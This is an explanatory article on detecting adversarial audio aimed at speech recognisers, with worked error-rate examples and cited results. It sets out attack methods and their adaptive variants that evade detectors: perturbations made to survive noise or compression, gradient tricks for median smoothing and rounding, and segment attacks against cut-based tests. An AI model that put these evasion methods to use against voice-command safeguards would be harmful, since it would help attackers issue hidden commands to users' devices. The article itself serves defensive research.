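# Detecting adversarial audio by comparing speech-recognition transcripts before and after a transformation

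## Adversarial audio and the transcript comparison test

Adversarial audio is a recording that someone has deliberately altered so that a speech recogniser transcribes it wrongly, while a listener notices little or no change. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, which research papers call automatic speech recognition (ASR). The alteration is a faint added signal called the perturbation. A targeted attack makes the recogniser output a phrase the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack only makes the transcript wrong. Targeted attacks get most of the attention because people now give voice commands to phones and speakers. In *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, Park, Ji and Kim (2021) give the example of a clip that sounds like "hello world" but is transcribed as "open the door".

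One way to detect adversarial audio is to transcribe the recording twice, once as it arrived and once after changing it slightly by compressing it, filtering it, or breaking it down and rebuilding it. Speech that nobody has tampered with (benign audio) should give nearly the same text both times. Adversarial audio often gives two quite different texts, so the test flags a recording when the difference is large enough. The recogniser needs no retraining, and the test adds only one transcription and the time needed to change the audio. The two kinds of recording behave differently because of how a recogniser arrives at its text.

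### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech. Park and colleagues divide the conversion of those numbers into text into three stages, which they describe for DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that many early attacks targeted. Mozilla based DeepSpeech on a design that Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) published in *Deep Speech*.

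The first stage extracts features. The software cuts the waveform into overlapping frames of 20 to 40 milliseconds and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It then regroups the frequencies on the mel scale, which spaces them roughly as human hearing does. Finally, it takes a logarithm and applies one further transform to produce a short list of numbers per frame, called the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients.

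The neural network, or acoustic model, then gives every symbol a score for each frame, and the scores are converted into probabilities. Deep Speech uses 29 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no character. The version that Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* produces 50 sets of probabilities per second.

Nobody speaks 50 characters a second, so a single spoken letter usually covers several frames. The last stage, decoding, has to turn the long frame-by-frame sequence into a phrase. DeepSpeech uses a scheme called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), to which Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, gives a visual guide. The rule is to merge repeated symbols and then drop the blanks. Writing ε for the blank, the sequence a a b ε ε b collapses to "abb"; without the blanks in the middle, the two b's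 would have merged into one. Many different sequences collapse to the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase $p$ is a sum over all of them:

$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of the symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$, and the sum runs over every sequence $\pi$ that collapses to $p$. An exact search for the most probable phrase would take far too long. Greedy decoding takes the top symbol in each frame and collapses the result. Beam search tracks many candidate sequences at once and picks the best phrase among them.

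Most systems also use a language model, which scores how plausible a string of words is as English. In an example from Hannun and colleagues, the network alone produced "what is the weather like in bostin right now", and the language model corrected "bostin" to "boston". It also changed "arther n tickets for the game" to "are there any tickets for the game". When the network gets a few letters wrong in ordinary speech, the language model therefore often corrects them before anyone sees the transcript.

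Many recognisers now use a last stage other than CTC. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems as of March 2026. CTC is still common among them, with 26 open models using it, but the most accurate systems generate text one token at a time with a transformer or a large language model. The best system gets about 5.4 per cent of words wrong on average across the English test sets, compared with 7.4 per cent for the best CTC model. The transcript comparison test uses only the output text, so it can run on either design.

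### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Training a recogniser adjusts the network's weights until the right transcripts become probable. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the audio until the wrong transcript becomes probable. Every stage up to the character probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker with full access to the recogniser can compute a gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each sample of the waveform and how much a small change would help.

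Carlini and Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, did this to DeepSpeech. Given a recording $x$ and a target phrase $p$, they searched for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser assigns to the target phrase, so it falls as that phrase becomes more likely. The constant $c$ sets the balance between these two terms, and $\tau$ caps the loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording. Each time the search succeeds, the attacker lowers $\tau$ and continues from the perturbation just found, until the search finds no solution. The search takes up to 5,000 small steps, using gradients backpropagated from the loss through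 the whole network and the feature extraction to the raw samples.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases for each, and counted a success only when the output matched the target exactly. Every attempt succeeded. The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, so their peak was about 3 per cent of the speech's. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. One clip took about an hour to produce on a single graphics card of the time. The same method made the system transcribe classical music as speech, with a louder perturbation of −20 dB, and transcribe nothing when a sentence was spoken, with a perturbation below −45 dB.

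In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner refined the attack to make the perturbations quieter. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". The ordinary loss keeps making the A more A-like, which makes the perturbation louder for a letter that is already right. They therefore switched to a loss that stops rewarding a letter once it is more probable than any alternative, and the average perturbation dropped from −31 to −38 dB. But the quieter clips were only sure to work under greedy decoding. When a beam search decoded the same probabilities from the same audio, the attack often failed, producing text that was closer to the target than to the original words but did not match it exactly.

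DeepSpeech is an old system now, but the attack still works. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran it against four recogniser designs, including OpenAI's Whisper. When the recogniser was set up as the attacker expected, the attack produced the exact target sentence for at least 92 of 100 English clips on every model.

### The decision rule and the hypothesis behind it

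The test itself fits on one line. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, write it for a recogniser $C$, a recording $x$ and a transformation $g$, meaning whatever change the detector makes to the recording before the second transcription. The detector flags $x$ as adversarial if

$$d\big(C(x),\, C(g(x))\big) > t$$

where $d$ is a distance between two texts and $t$ is the threshold. Nothing in the rule refers to the true words, which the detector does not know.

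The rule works only if $g$ changes the transcript of adversarial audio and leaves the transcript of benign audio the same. Hussain and colleagues hypothesise that both conditions hold. A recogniser's output on adversarial audio often changes a great deal when the input changes slightly, whereas its output on ordinary speech usually stays the same under small random disturbances.

The idea predates its use on speech. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) used it to detect manipulated images. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), a reply about how to evade that detector, describes the premise that common attacks "overfit to specifics of x and are not robust". Adding noise to a manipulated image partly undoes the manipulation and moves the classifier's scores back towards the true answer. Natural images do not show this shift, and *The Odds are Odd* suggests this is because engineers commonly add small amounts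 of noise during training to keep the output stable under it.

The same reason applies to speech. Hannun and colleagues mixed background noise from many short clips into their training recordings, and they played loud noise through speakers' headphones to make them speak louder and change their inflection, as people do in a noisy room. The resulting training data included many distorted versions of ordinary sentences but no distorted versions of the attacker's perturbation.

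The other half of the explanation is that attackers search for quiet perturbations. An attacker who keeps lowering the perturbation's volume until the attack is about to fail ends up close to the point of failure. Park and colleagues found signs of this in DeepSpeech. For 50 benign and 50 adversarial clips, they measured how far the top-scoring character led the runner-up. The leads clustered around 4 to 6 points on the network's raw scale in the adversarial clips, but spread much more widely in the benign clips, up to about 10. The difference was larger when they measured the lead over the third-placed character. They conjecture that the adversarial leads are small because the audio must still sound like the original sentence while being transcribed as another. The pattern is what the hypothesis predicts, though 50 clips of each kind on one recogniser are not enough to confirm it.

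There is also direct evidence. Carlini and Wagner remark, without giving counts, that random noise too weak to change the transcript of normal speech will make an adversarial clip lose its target phrase. *ADAGIO* (2018), an interactive demonstration built around DeepSpeech, calls adversarial perturbations "extremely fragile" under MP3 compression and under AMR, a speech-coding format. It limits this claim to non-adaptive perturbations, which are made by someone who did not plan for the compression.

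An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner had already shown how one might work in the paper that introduced the original attack. They optimised the perturbation so that the recogniser would still output the target phrase after noise was added at −30 dB, and the search succeeded. The perturbation grew by about 10 dB, roughly three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 dB, between five and six times the amplitude. Adversarial audio is therefore fragile because the perturbation is made as quiet as possible against one fixed recogniser. An attacker can overcome this by making the perturbation louder, so tests should measure how much louder it has to be to survive a given transformation.

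### Measuring the distance between two transcripts

Nearly all the detectors use an error rate borrowed from the evaluation of speech recognisers. Take the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other; this number is the edit distance. Divide it by a text length and the result is the character error rate, or CER. Counting whole words gives the word error rate, or WER. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, write the standard formula as

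$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

with $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions and $I$ insertions, and with $N$ the length of the correct text. Hussain and colleagues divide by the longer of the two texts instead, which suits a detector better, since it has no correct text to divide by.

A pair of transcripts from *WaveGuard* shows the calculation. An attack on Lingvo, a recogniser from Google, made a clip transcribe as "hey google". After the detector had reduced the clip's sampling rate and restored it, the same recogniser wrote "this is no place for you". The first text has 10 characters, counting the space, and the second has 24. In the best alignment five characters of "hey google" stay (h, the space, an o, the l and the final e), five others change, and 14 new ones go in. The edit distance is therefore 19, and

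$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{19}{\max(10,\,24)} = \frac{19}{24} \approx 0.79$$

In words, the two transcripts share nothing. Two substitutions and four insertions over six words make a WER of 1.

For comparison, Hussain and colleagues print the benign sentence "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about". All five transformations they tried left its transcript unchanged, so its distance is 0 each time. Any threshold from 0 up to just under 0.79 would separate these two recordings, but real collections don't separate as cleanly.

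The standard word error rate (WER) can exceed 1 because a recogniser may write far more words than were spoken. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example from Whisper Large in which the spoken sentence has ten words, "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". Under attack, the transcript runs to 24 words and repeats "have fun watching people?" three times. The paper reports a WER of 250 per cent, which is correct only if each question mark counts as a word; on the words alone it would be 220 per cent. Hussain and colleagues instead divide by the length of the longer text, which keeps the distance between 0 and 1.

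### Detecting an attack and recovering the words

In the "hey google" case, the second transcript matched what the speaker had said, but one match doesn't show that the transformation cleans the recording or that the second transcript can replace the first. Some early work did aim to recover the original words this way. In *ADAGIO*, a user makes DeepSpeech transcribe "joanna" as "marissa", then applies MP3 compression and gets "joanna" back.

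Recovering the true words from adversarial audio is much harder than detecting it. Yang and colleagues measured recovery by comparing the transcript's error against the true words before and after a transformation. Rounding each sample to a multiple of 256 cut the error on adversarial clips to 0.28 of its original value for LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, but only to 0.74 for Common Voice. The rounding also raised the error on benign recordings by factors of 1.13 and 1.56, so a system that transcribes only the transformed audio would make more mistakes on ordinary speech.

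A detector only needs the transcript to change, even if filtering fails to recover what the speaker said. In another *WaveGuard* example, the speaker said "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", but the attack made DeepSpeech output "browse to evil dot com". After filtering, DeepSpeech output "srown to withe cot gom". The two outputs differ by ten edits over 22 characters, a CER of 0.45. This exceeds the threshold of 0.32 that Hussain and colleagues set for that filter, so the detector flags the recording. The system can then refuse the command or ask the user to repeat it. Benign recordings that pass keep their original, undamaged transcript.

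### False alarms, misses and the ROC curve

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a benign recording, and it makes a miss when it lets an adversarial recording through. The false alarm rate (called the false positive rate in the papers) is the share of benign recordings it flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of adversarial recordings it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The invented counts below, for 100 recordings of each kind, show the usual pattern.

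| Threshold $t$ | Benign flagged | Adversarial flagged | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 6 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0% | 55% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of adversarial recordings caught against the false alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. A perfect detector reaches the top left corner, where it catches every adversarial recording and raises no false alarms. Random guessing follows the diagonal.

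The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) summarizes the plot in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial recording has a larger transcript distance than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Ties at zero are common among short, clear sentences. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value below 0.5 means that adversarial recordings tend to have the smaller distances, which a clever attacker can cause. Joining the four points in the table to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.98.

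AUC does not account for how rare attacks are, so a detector with an AUC of 0.98 can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Hussain and colleagues point out that a voice assistant receives far more legitimate commands than hostile ones. If 10 recordings in 10,000 are adversarial, the detector will catch eight of them at a threshold of 0.5 and also interrupt about 100 legitimate commands.

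## Spoken-command classifiers: checking whether compression or noise changes the answer

The first detectors for spoken commands borrowed from feature squeezing, a comparison test for images. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, observed that digital images hold far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers many ways to alter an image unnoticed. They removed some of this detail by reducing the number of colour levels or blurring the image, then checked whether the classifier's output changed. For example, a detector might round every pixel of a handwritten digit, on a scale from 0 to 1, to pure black or pure white. Shifting a pixel by 0.3 then has no effect if the pixel started below 0.2 or above 0.8, because it still rounds to the same value.

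An image classifier gives a probability for each possible answer, so Xu and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after simplifying the image. This score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one answer before the change and a different one after it. They applied several simplifications to each image and kept the largest score. They set the threshold using only ordinary images, choosing a value that no more than 5 per cent of their scores exceeded.

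The best combinations caught 98 per cent of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85 per cent on two collections of colour photographs, with false alarm rates between 4 and just over 8 per cent. The detector missed two of the oldest attacks far more often than the newer ones, catching only 21 per cent of one and 55 per cent of the other on one of the photograph collections. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the older attacks make larger changes, while the detector's simplifications are best at undoing small ones.

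They suggested lossy compression as another simplification to try. The following year, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) tried it on speech in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*.

### Ten words and a distance of 0 or 1

The target was the Speech Commands model, a small neural network that takes a one-second clip and picks one of ten words, such as "yes", "stop" or "left". It also has labels for silence and unknown words, and it gets about 90 per cent of clips right. Automated telephone menus use classifiers of this kind. Because the output is a single word, the detector doesn't need an edit distance and flags the clip if the word changes. This amounts to a distance of either 0 or 1, and every threshold in between gives the same detector. Each transformation therefore has one false alarm rate and one miss rate instead of an ROC curve.

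The adversarial clips came from a method in *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018). It needs only the probabilities that the classifier returns, not gradients or knowledge of the network's internals. The algorithm makes many copies of a clip, adds random noise to some samples in each, and uses the classifier to get the target word's probability for every copy. Copies with higher probabilities are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The algorithm mixes pairs of parents, occasionally adds more noise, and repeats until the classifier picks the target word or 500 rounds have passed.

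The attack adds noise only to the eight least significant bits of each 16-bit sample, so the noise never exceeds 1 per cent of the maximum amplitude. The attack reached its target word 87 per cent of the time and took a median of 37 seconds per clip. When 23 people labelled the successful clips, they chose the original word 89 per cent of the time and the attacker's word 0.6 per cent of the time.

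Rajaratnam and colleagues generated 20 such clips for each of the 90 pairings of an original word with a different target word. They tested six transformations on the resulting 1,800 adversarial clips and on 1,800 randomly chosen benign ones. They report precision, which is the share of flagged clips that really were adversarial, and recall, which is the share of adversarial clips that the detector flagged (100 per cent minus the miss rate). Because the test set holds equal numbers of both kinds, precision $P$ and recall $R$ also determine the false alarm rate:

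$$\text{false alarm rate} = R \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to their results.

| Transformation | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| MP3 | 93.7% | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC | 95.0% | 81.2% | 4.3% |
| Opus | 94.5% | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Panning and lengthening | 95.8% | 82.4% | 3.6% |
| Speex | 93.7% | 88.5% | 6.0% |

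The band-pass filter removes frequencies above and below the range of human speech. It rarely changed the answer on a benign clip, but it missed three in five adversarial ones, so much of the perturbation probably lies within the speech range. Panning changes the balance between the stereo channels so that the sound seems to come from one side. Rajaratnam and colleagues combined it with stretching the clip by 1 per cent. This combination caught more attacks than every codec except Speex, and raised fewer false alarms than any of the codecs.

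### What a speech codec discards

A codec compresses audio and then rebuilds it. MP3 and AAC handle any kind of sound, whereas Speex is for speech, mainly internet calls. Speex uses a simple model of the voice in which the vocal cords produce a raw sound and the vocal tract filters it (Valin, 2016, *Speex*). For every 20 milliseconds of audio, the encoder stores the settings of that filter. It also stores the pitch and picks entries from a codebook, a fixed list of short waveforms, to fill in what the pitch does not account for. In the 3.95-kilobit-per-second mode, the codebook has 32 entries of 20 samples each. Because the encoder must represent every 20 samples with one of these 32 waveforms, a perturbation made of many small, independent changes to individual samples has little chance of surviving.

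Two other features of Speex probably help. The encoder tolerates more error at frequencies where the speech is loud, so a faint perturbation at those frequencies has little influence on which entry it picks. At low bit rates, the wideband mode stores only the rough spectral shape of the upper half of the frequency range and fills in the detail by copying from the lower half, so any fine detail the attacker added to the upper half is lost.

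The table supports this explanation only in part. Opus, the modern successor to Speex, did no better than AAC, which has no model of the voice. Speex also had the highest false alarm rate of the six, so some of its lead may come from altering the audio more. *ADAGIO* found a similar trade-off on DeepSpeech with the speech codec AMR. Both AMR and MP3 cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.5 per cent to zero. On attacked clips, AMR gave a lower WER than MP3 (0.67 against 0.78). On clean clips, however, AMR raised the WER from 0.37 to 0.49, while MP3 raised it only to 0.40.

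More recent work uses neural codecs, which learn their encoder, decoder and codebooks from data. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) applies the comparison test to systems that check who is speaking. Its rationale is that a codec keeps only essential information, which excludes perturbations designed to be imperceptible.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared three neural codecs with MP3 and Opus on full speech recognisers. They measured how well each codec recovers the words and did not test attack detection. An untargeted attack raised Whisper's word error rate (WER) from 5 to 38 per cent. Opus reduced it to 19 per cent and the neural codecs to between 9 and 11. On wav2vec 2.0, which the attack had harmed less, Opus and MP3 raised the WER from 10 per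 cent to about 17. Prescott and colleagues ran both at very low bit rates, 4.5 kilobits per second for Opus and 8 for MP3. A detector using them at those bit rates would probably raise many false alarms on ordinary sentences.

### Combining the transformations by vote

The six transformations distort audio in different ways, so Rajaratnam and colleagues gave each a vote. In their majority scheme, the detector flags a clip if at least three of the six change the answer (a tie counts as a flag). This gave 96.1 per cent precision and 88.1 per cent recall. They then used half the clips to find the number of votes that best balanced precision and recall, and tested the result on the other half. The best number was two, which gave 93.5 per cent precision and 91.2 per cent recall. The false alarm rates follow from the same formula as before:

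$$\text{three votes: } 0.881 \times \frac{0.039}{0.961} \approx 3.6\% \qquad \text{two votes: } 0.912 \times \frac{0.065}{0.935} \approx 6.3\%$$

Requiring two votes instead of three catches about three more of every hundred attacks but also flags about three more of every hundred benign clips. That is a bad trade-off when benign clips vastly outnumber attacks. Majority voting looks better compared with Speex alone. It catches almost the same share of attacks and cuts the false alarm rate from 6.0 to 3.6 per cent, but it requires running the classifier seven times per clip instead of twice.

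More elaborate combinations did worse overall. Rajaratnam and colleagues tried the feature-squeezing score, which is the largest change in probabilities across the six transformations. Recall rose to 92.4 per cent, but precision fell to 76.9 per cent, which implies a false alarm rate of about 28 per cent. With this score, a benign clip is judged by the transformation that disturbs it most. They also trained decision-tree methods on all 84 probabilities (12 labels for each of seven versions of the clip). The best of these reached 94.4 per cent recall with a false alarm rate of 12.5 per cent. They suggest that 1,800 training clips may have been too few for that many inputs.

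The two-vote detector tended to miss attacks that shifted a clip's average frequency less. Rajaratnam and colleagues found an average shift of 1,176 Hz in the clips it caught and 988 Hz in those it missed, a statistically significant difference. They conclude that the missed perturbations were at lower frequencies, mixed in with the speech, where a transformation cannot easily remove them without harming the words.

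The classifier had correctly identified only 40.4 per cent of the benign clips that set off false alarms, compared with 92.7 per cent of the benign clips that passed. About three in five false alarms therefore involved commands that the classifier had already got wrong, and asking the user to repeat those is useful.

### Noise flooding

A fixed transformation reveals only whether the answer changes. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how much disturbance it takes to change it. They adapted the idea from a defence for images that deliberately corrupts some of the pixels. Their detector works as follows:

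1. Classify the clip and record the answer.
2. Raise the noise limit $\epsilon$, which starts at 0, by a fixed step $s$.
3. Draw a random whole number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ for every sample, filter this noise to a chosen frequency band if desired, and add it to the original clip.
4. Classify the noisy clip. If the answer has changed, or $\epsilon$ has reached its maximum, stop and return $\epsilon$ as the score. Otherwise go back to step 2.

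A low score means a little noise was enough to change the answer, so this detector flags clips whose score falls *below* the threshold. Rajaratnam and Kalita increased the noise in steps of 50 on the 16-bit scale and chose the threshold using a training set of adversarial and benign clips.

Prescott and colleagues have since found that random noise of up to 2 per cent of the peak amplitude raised Whisper's WER only from 5.3 to 6.1 per cent, while an attack within the same limit raised it to 95.5 per cent.

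Scoring a clip takes up to $\lceil \epsilon_{\max}/s \rceil$ queries to the classifier, on top of the first. Smaller steps give a more precise score but need more queries. Benign clips tend to need the most queries, because a clip that withstands noise well keeps the loop running until the limit. On a full recogniser, Pizarro and colleagues measured an average delay of 7.36 seconds per clip in a 2026 retest.

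Rajaratnam and Kalita tried noise across the whole spectrum and in four bands, each 2,000 Hz wide. Whole-spectrum noise gave 89.8 per cent precision and 93.1 per cent recall. Noise below 2,000 Hz, where most of the information in speech lies, did about as well, and the results got worse with each higher band. Precision in the top band, from 6,000 to 8,000 Hz, was only 82.0 per cent. The best detector fed all five scores into a decision-tree method called extreme gradient boosting and reached 91.8 per cent precision and 93.5 per cent recall. On the test set of 856 adversarial and 900 benign clips, it wrongly flagged roughly 71 benign clips, or 8 per cent of them.

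These figures look slightly better than those of the two-vote detector, but the test was easier. Rajaratnam and Kalita generated 1,800 adversarial clips and left out the 128 that failed to fool the classifier. The earlier study made its 1,800 clips by the same method and scored its detectors on all of them. If a similar share failed there, about 7 per cent of its "adversarial" clips were harmless, and those could account for most of the 8.8 per cent that the two-vote detector missed. Xu and colleagues had avoided this problem by counting failed attacks separately, and their detectors flagged only 20 to 25 per cent of those.

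Noise flooding's good results on ten words did not carry over fully to sentences. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) tested it on seven full recognisers in four languages. Its AUC averaged about 0.90 against targeted attacks, but 0.59, not far above guessing, against an untargeted version of the genetic attack. They suggest this attack is hard to detect because it changes so little of the transcript.

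### Attackers who know about the detector

Neither 2018 study tested an adaptive attack, and both acknowledge that one might succeed. Both cite He and colleagues (2017), who broke an early version of feature squeezing by adding the distance between the classifier's two outputs to the quantity the attack minimises. The attack then searches for an image that fools the classifier both before and after the simplification.

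Xu and colleagues reran this attack on their final detector for handwritten digits, which had a much lower threshold. The attack succeeded 68 per cent of the time when any wrong answer would do, and 24 to 44 per cent of the time when the attacker needed a particular wrong answer. Many of the resulting images were unrecognisable, and capping the change to each pixel at 0.3 reduced the success rate to 1 per cent or less. Without the cap, randomly varying the rounding cutoff reduced the 68 per cent success rate to 17 per cent, but an attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5 per cent.

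For speech, Rajaratnam and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade the two-vote detector by concentrating the perturbation at the frequencies of the voice, although listeners would then be more likely to hear it. A codebook does not stop an informed attacker either. Picking the nearest entry is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, so Prescott and colleagues first attacked the neural codecs using a crude substitute for that gradient, and Whisper's WER stayed near 7 per cent. They then computed the attack using a smooth weighted average of the entries and tested it on the real codec. The WER rose substantially at light and moderate codebook depths, and most of the advantage of choosing a moderate depth disappeared.

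## Comparing part of a recording with the whole, and how that detector was broken

A detector can transform a recording of a full sentence by cutting it short, which would be useless on a one-word command. Compression and noise alter the sound throughout, but a cut leaves the opening unchanged. A recogniser should transcribe the opening of an ordinary sentence the same way whether or not the rest follows. Yang and colleagues built a detector on that expectation and named it after temporal dependency, the correlation between neighbouring stretches of speech.

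### Transcribing the opening on its own

The detector works in four steps:

1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Keep only the opening, usually the first half, and transcribe that.
3. Count the characters in the opening's transcript and take the same number from the start of the full transcript.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance between these two pieces of text exceeds the threshold.

Step 3 matches the texts by length because half the playing time rarely contains exactly half the letters.

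Yang and colleagues give the example of an ordinary sentence, "then good bye said the rats and they went home". The speech recognizer transcribed its first half as "then good bye said the raps", which has 27 characters. The first 27 characters of the full transcript are "then good bye said the rats". The two differ in one character out of 27, so the CER is about 0.04, and in one word out of six, so the WER is 0.17.

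In an adversarial clip with the target "this is an adversarial example", the first half on its own gave "thes on adequate". That has 16 characters, and the first 16 characters of the target are "this is an adver". Ten of them have to change, so

$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{10}{16} \approx 0.63$$

and no word matches, which makes the WER 1. A longer target, "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", shrank to "he goes cancer".

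Yang and colleagues suggest that an attack which forces the output towards a target fails to preserve the temporal structure of the original. DeepSpeech's design suggests a more specific reason. Its network processes the audio in both directions, so the probabilities for an early frame also depend on later frames. The attacker tunes the perturbation in the first half with the second half present. Removing the second half changes the probabilities in the first, and the attacker's characters probably lead by too small a margin to remain the most likely.

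### How well it worked

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on DeepSpeech with 50 clips from Common Voice and 50 from LibriSpeech, which they attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method. They compared three ways of measuring the distance. Two were WER and CER, and the other was the longest common prefix, the number of characters the texts share before they first differ. These are the AUCs with the cut at the halfway point:

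| Distance | Common Voice | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| CER | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Longest common prefix | 0.859 | 0.806 |

The common prefix probably did worst because one wrongly transcribed letter near the start of a benign sentence ends the match, no matter how well the rest agrees. WER and CER count that letter as one error and still compare the rest of the sentence. For comparison, a small neural network that Yang and colleagues trained to tell adversarial from benign clips reached only 0.712 and 0.645.

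Moving the cut later improved detection slightly. With the cut at four-fifths of the recording, the AUC rose to 0.955 for WER and 0.969 for CER, then fell slightly at five-sixths. A later cut leaves more text to compare but disturbs the recogniser less. With so few clips, differences of two or three hundredths could easily be due to chance.

The detector also needs enough speech to cut. Yang and colleagues did not test it on one-second commands. Pizarro and colleagues retested it in 2026 and measured AUCs of 0.81 to 0.96, but they had to leave out utterances of one or two words because the detector failed on them completely.

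On longer clips the original result held up well on newer recognisers, at least against attackers who ignore the detector. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.95 against Carlini and Wagner's attack on seven recognisers, ranging from 0.86 on an Italian one to 0.99 on a Mandarin one. They also chose thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 1 per cent. Averaged over two targeted attacks and over clean and noisy speech, the detector then classified 86.7 per cent of clips correctly, with an actual false alarm rate of 3 per cent. Since the test sets held equal numbers of adversarial and benign clips, the share of attacks it caught was

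$$2 \times 0.867 - (1 - 0.03) \approx 0.76$$

So an AUC that looks close to perfect left roughly one attack in four undetected at a strict threshold.

### Repairs that an informed attacker defeats

Yang and colleagues turned to cutting partly because ordinary transformations had disappointed them. Quantisation, which rounds samples to multiples of a fixed step, only partly recovered the speaker's words. They had also tested smoothing, downsampling and an autoencoder. Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or median of itself and its neighbours, three on each side in the main test. Downsampling halves the sampling rate from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second and then reconstructs the missing samples. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the audio and rebuilds it, which is meant to make the result resemble ordinary speech.

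The autoencoder failed even against an attacker who had not planned for it. On LibriSpeech it left the WER of adversarial clips at 99 per cent and raised the WER of benign clips from 3 to 30 per cent. Rounding, smoothing and downsampling did better. Median smoothing lowered the WER of adversarial clips from 103 to 35 per cent, and downsampling lowered it to 41 per cent. Rounding to multiples of 256 lowered it slightly further than either. Downsampling also raised the WER of benign clips to 12 per cent.

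Yang and colleagues designed an attack for each of these three transformations. Downsampling was the simplest to attack, because the attacker can limit the perturbation to the samples it keeps. Averaging is a weighted sum, so gradients pass through it directly. Each median depends on a single sample, so the attacker sends the gradient back to that sample.

Rounding looks harder, since it has no useful gradient at all. The attacker gets round this by using only perturbations that are already whole multiples of the step $q$. If $Q$ stands for rounding to the nearest multiple of $q$, and $\delta$ contains only whole numbers, then

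$$Q(x + q\delta) = Q(x) + q\delta$$

The rounding changes the speech slightly but leaves the perturbation unchanged. The table shows how often each attack still produced its target after the repair, and how loud the perturbation was relative to the speech.

| Repair | Success, LibriSpeech | Success, Common Voice | Loudness, LibriSpeech | Loudness, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | −36.1 dB | −35.7 dB |
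| Downsampling | 92% | 90% | −21.4 dB | −20.9 dB |
| Median smoothing | 98% | 96% | −23.6 dB | −23.4 dB |
| Rounding to 256 | 98% | 100% | −11.0 dB | −9.5 dB |

All three repairs failed by success rate, but the attacker had to make the perturbation louder by very different amounts. Beating the median filter took about 12 dB, a fourfold increase in amplitude. Beating the rounding took about 25 dB, because the smallest possible change to any sample is now 256, and the perturbation's peak reached 28 to 34 per cent of the speech's peak. Yang and colleagues describe the increase as small enough for listeners to ignore, but they also give −15 dB as the upper end of the tolerable range. Both rounding figures are well above that limit, so the attack would be hard to hide from listeners.

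These attacks were also easier than evading a comparison test. An attacker defeating a repair needs only the repaired audio to produce the target phrase, whereas one evading a detector needs the original and transformed audio to produce matching transcripts.

### The first attempts to evade the cut

Yang and colleagues tried three attack strategies against the cutting detector, assuming the attacker knows exactly where the cut falls. They concluded that the detector resists all three.

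In the segment attack, the attacker perturbs only the opening of the recording, hoping that the recogniser will transcribe the whole recording as the target. This worked for 2 per cent of the clips. The speaker's words from the untouched second half showed up in the transcript. One attempt to produce "this is an adversarial example" was transcribed as "this is an adversarial losin ver", in which "losin ver" is what remained of "lost in reverie".

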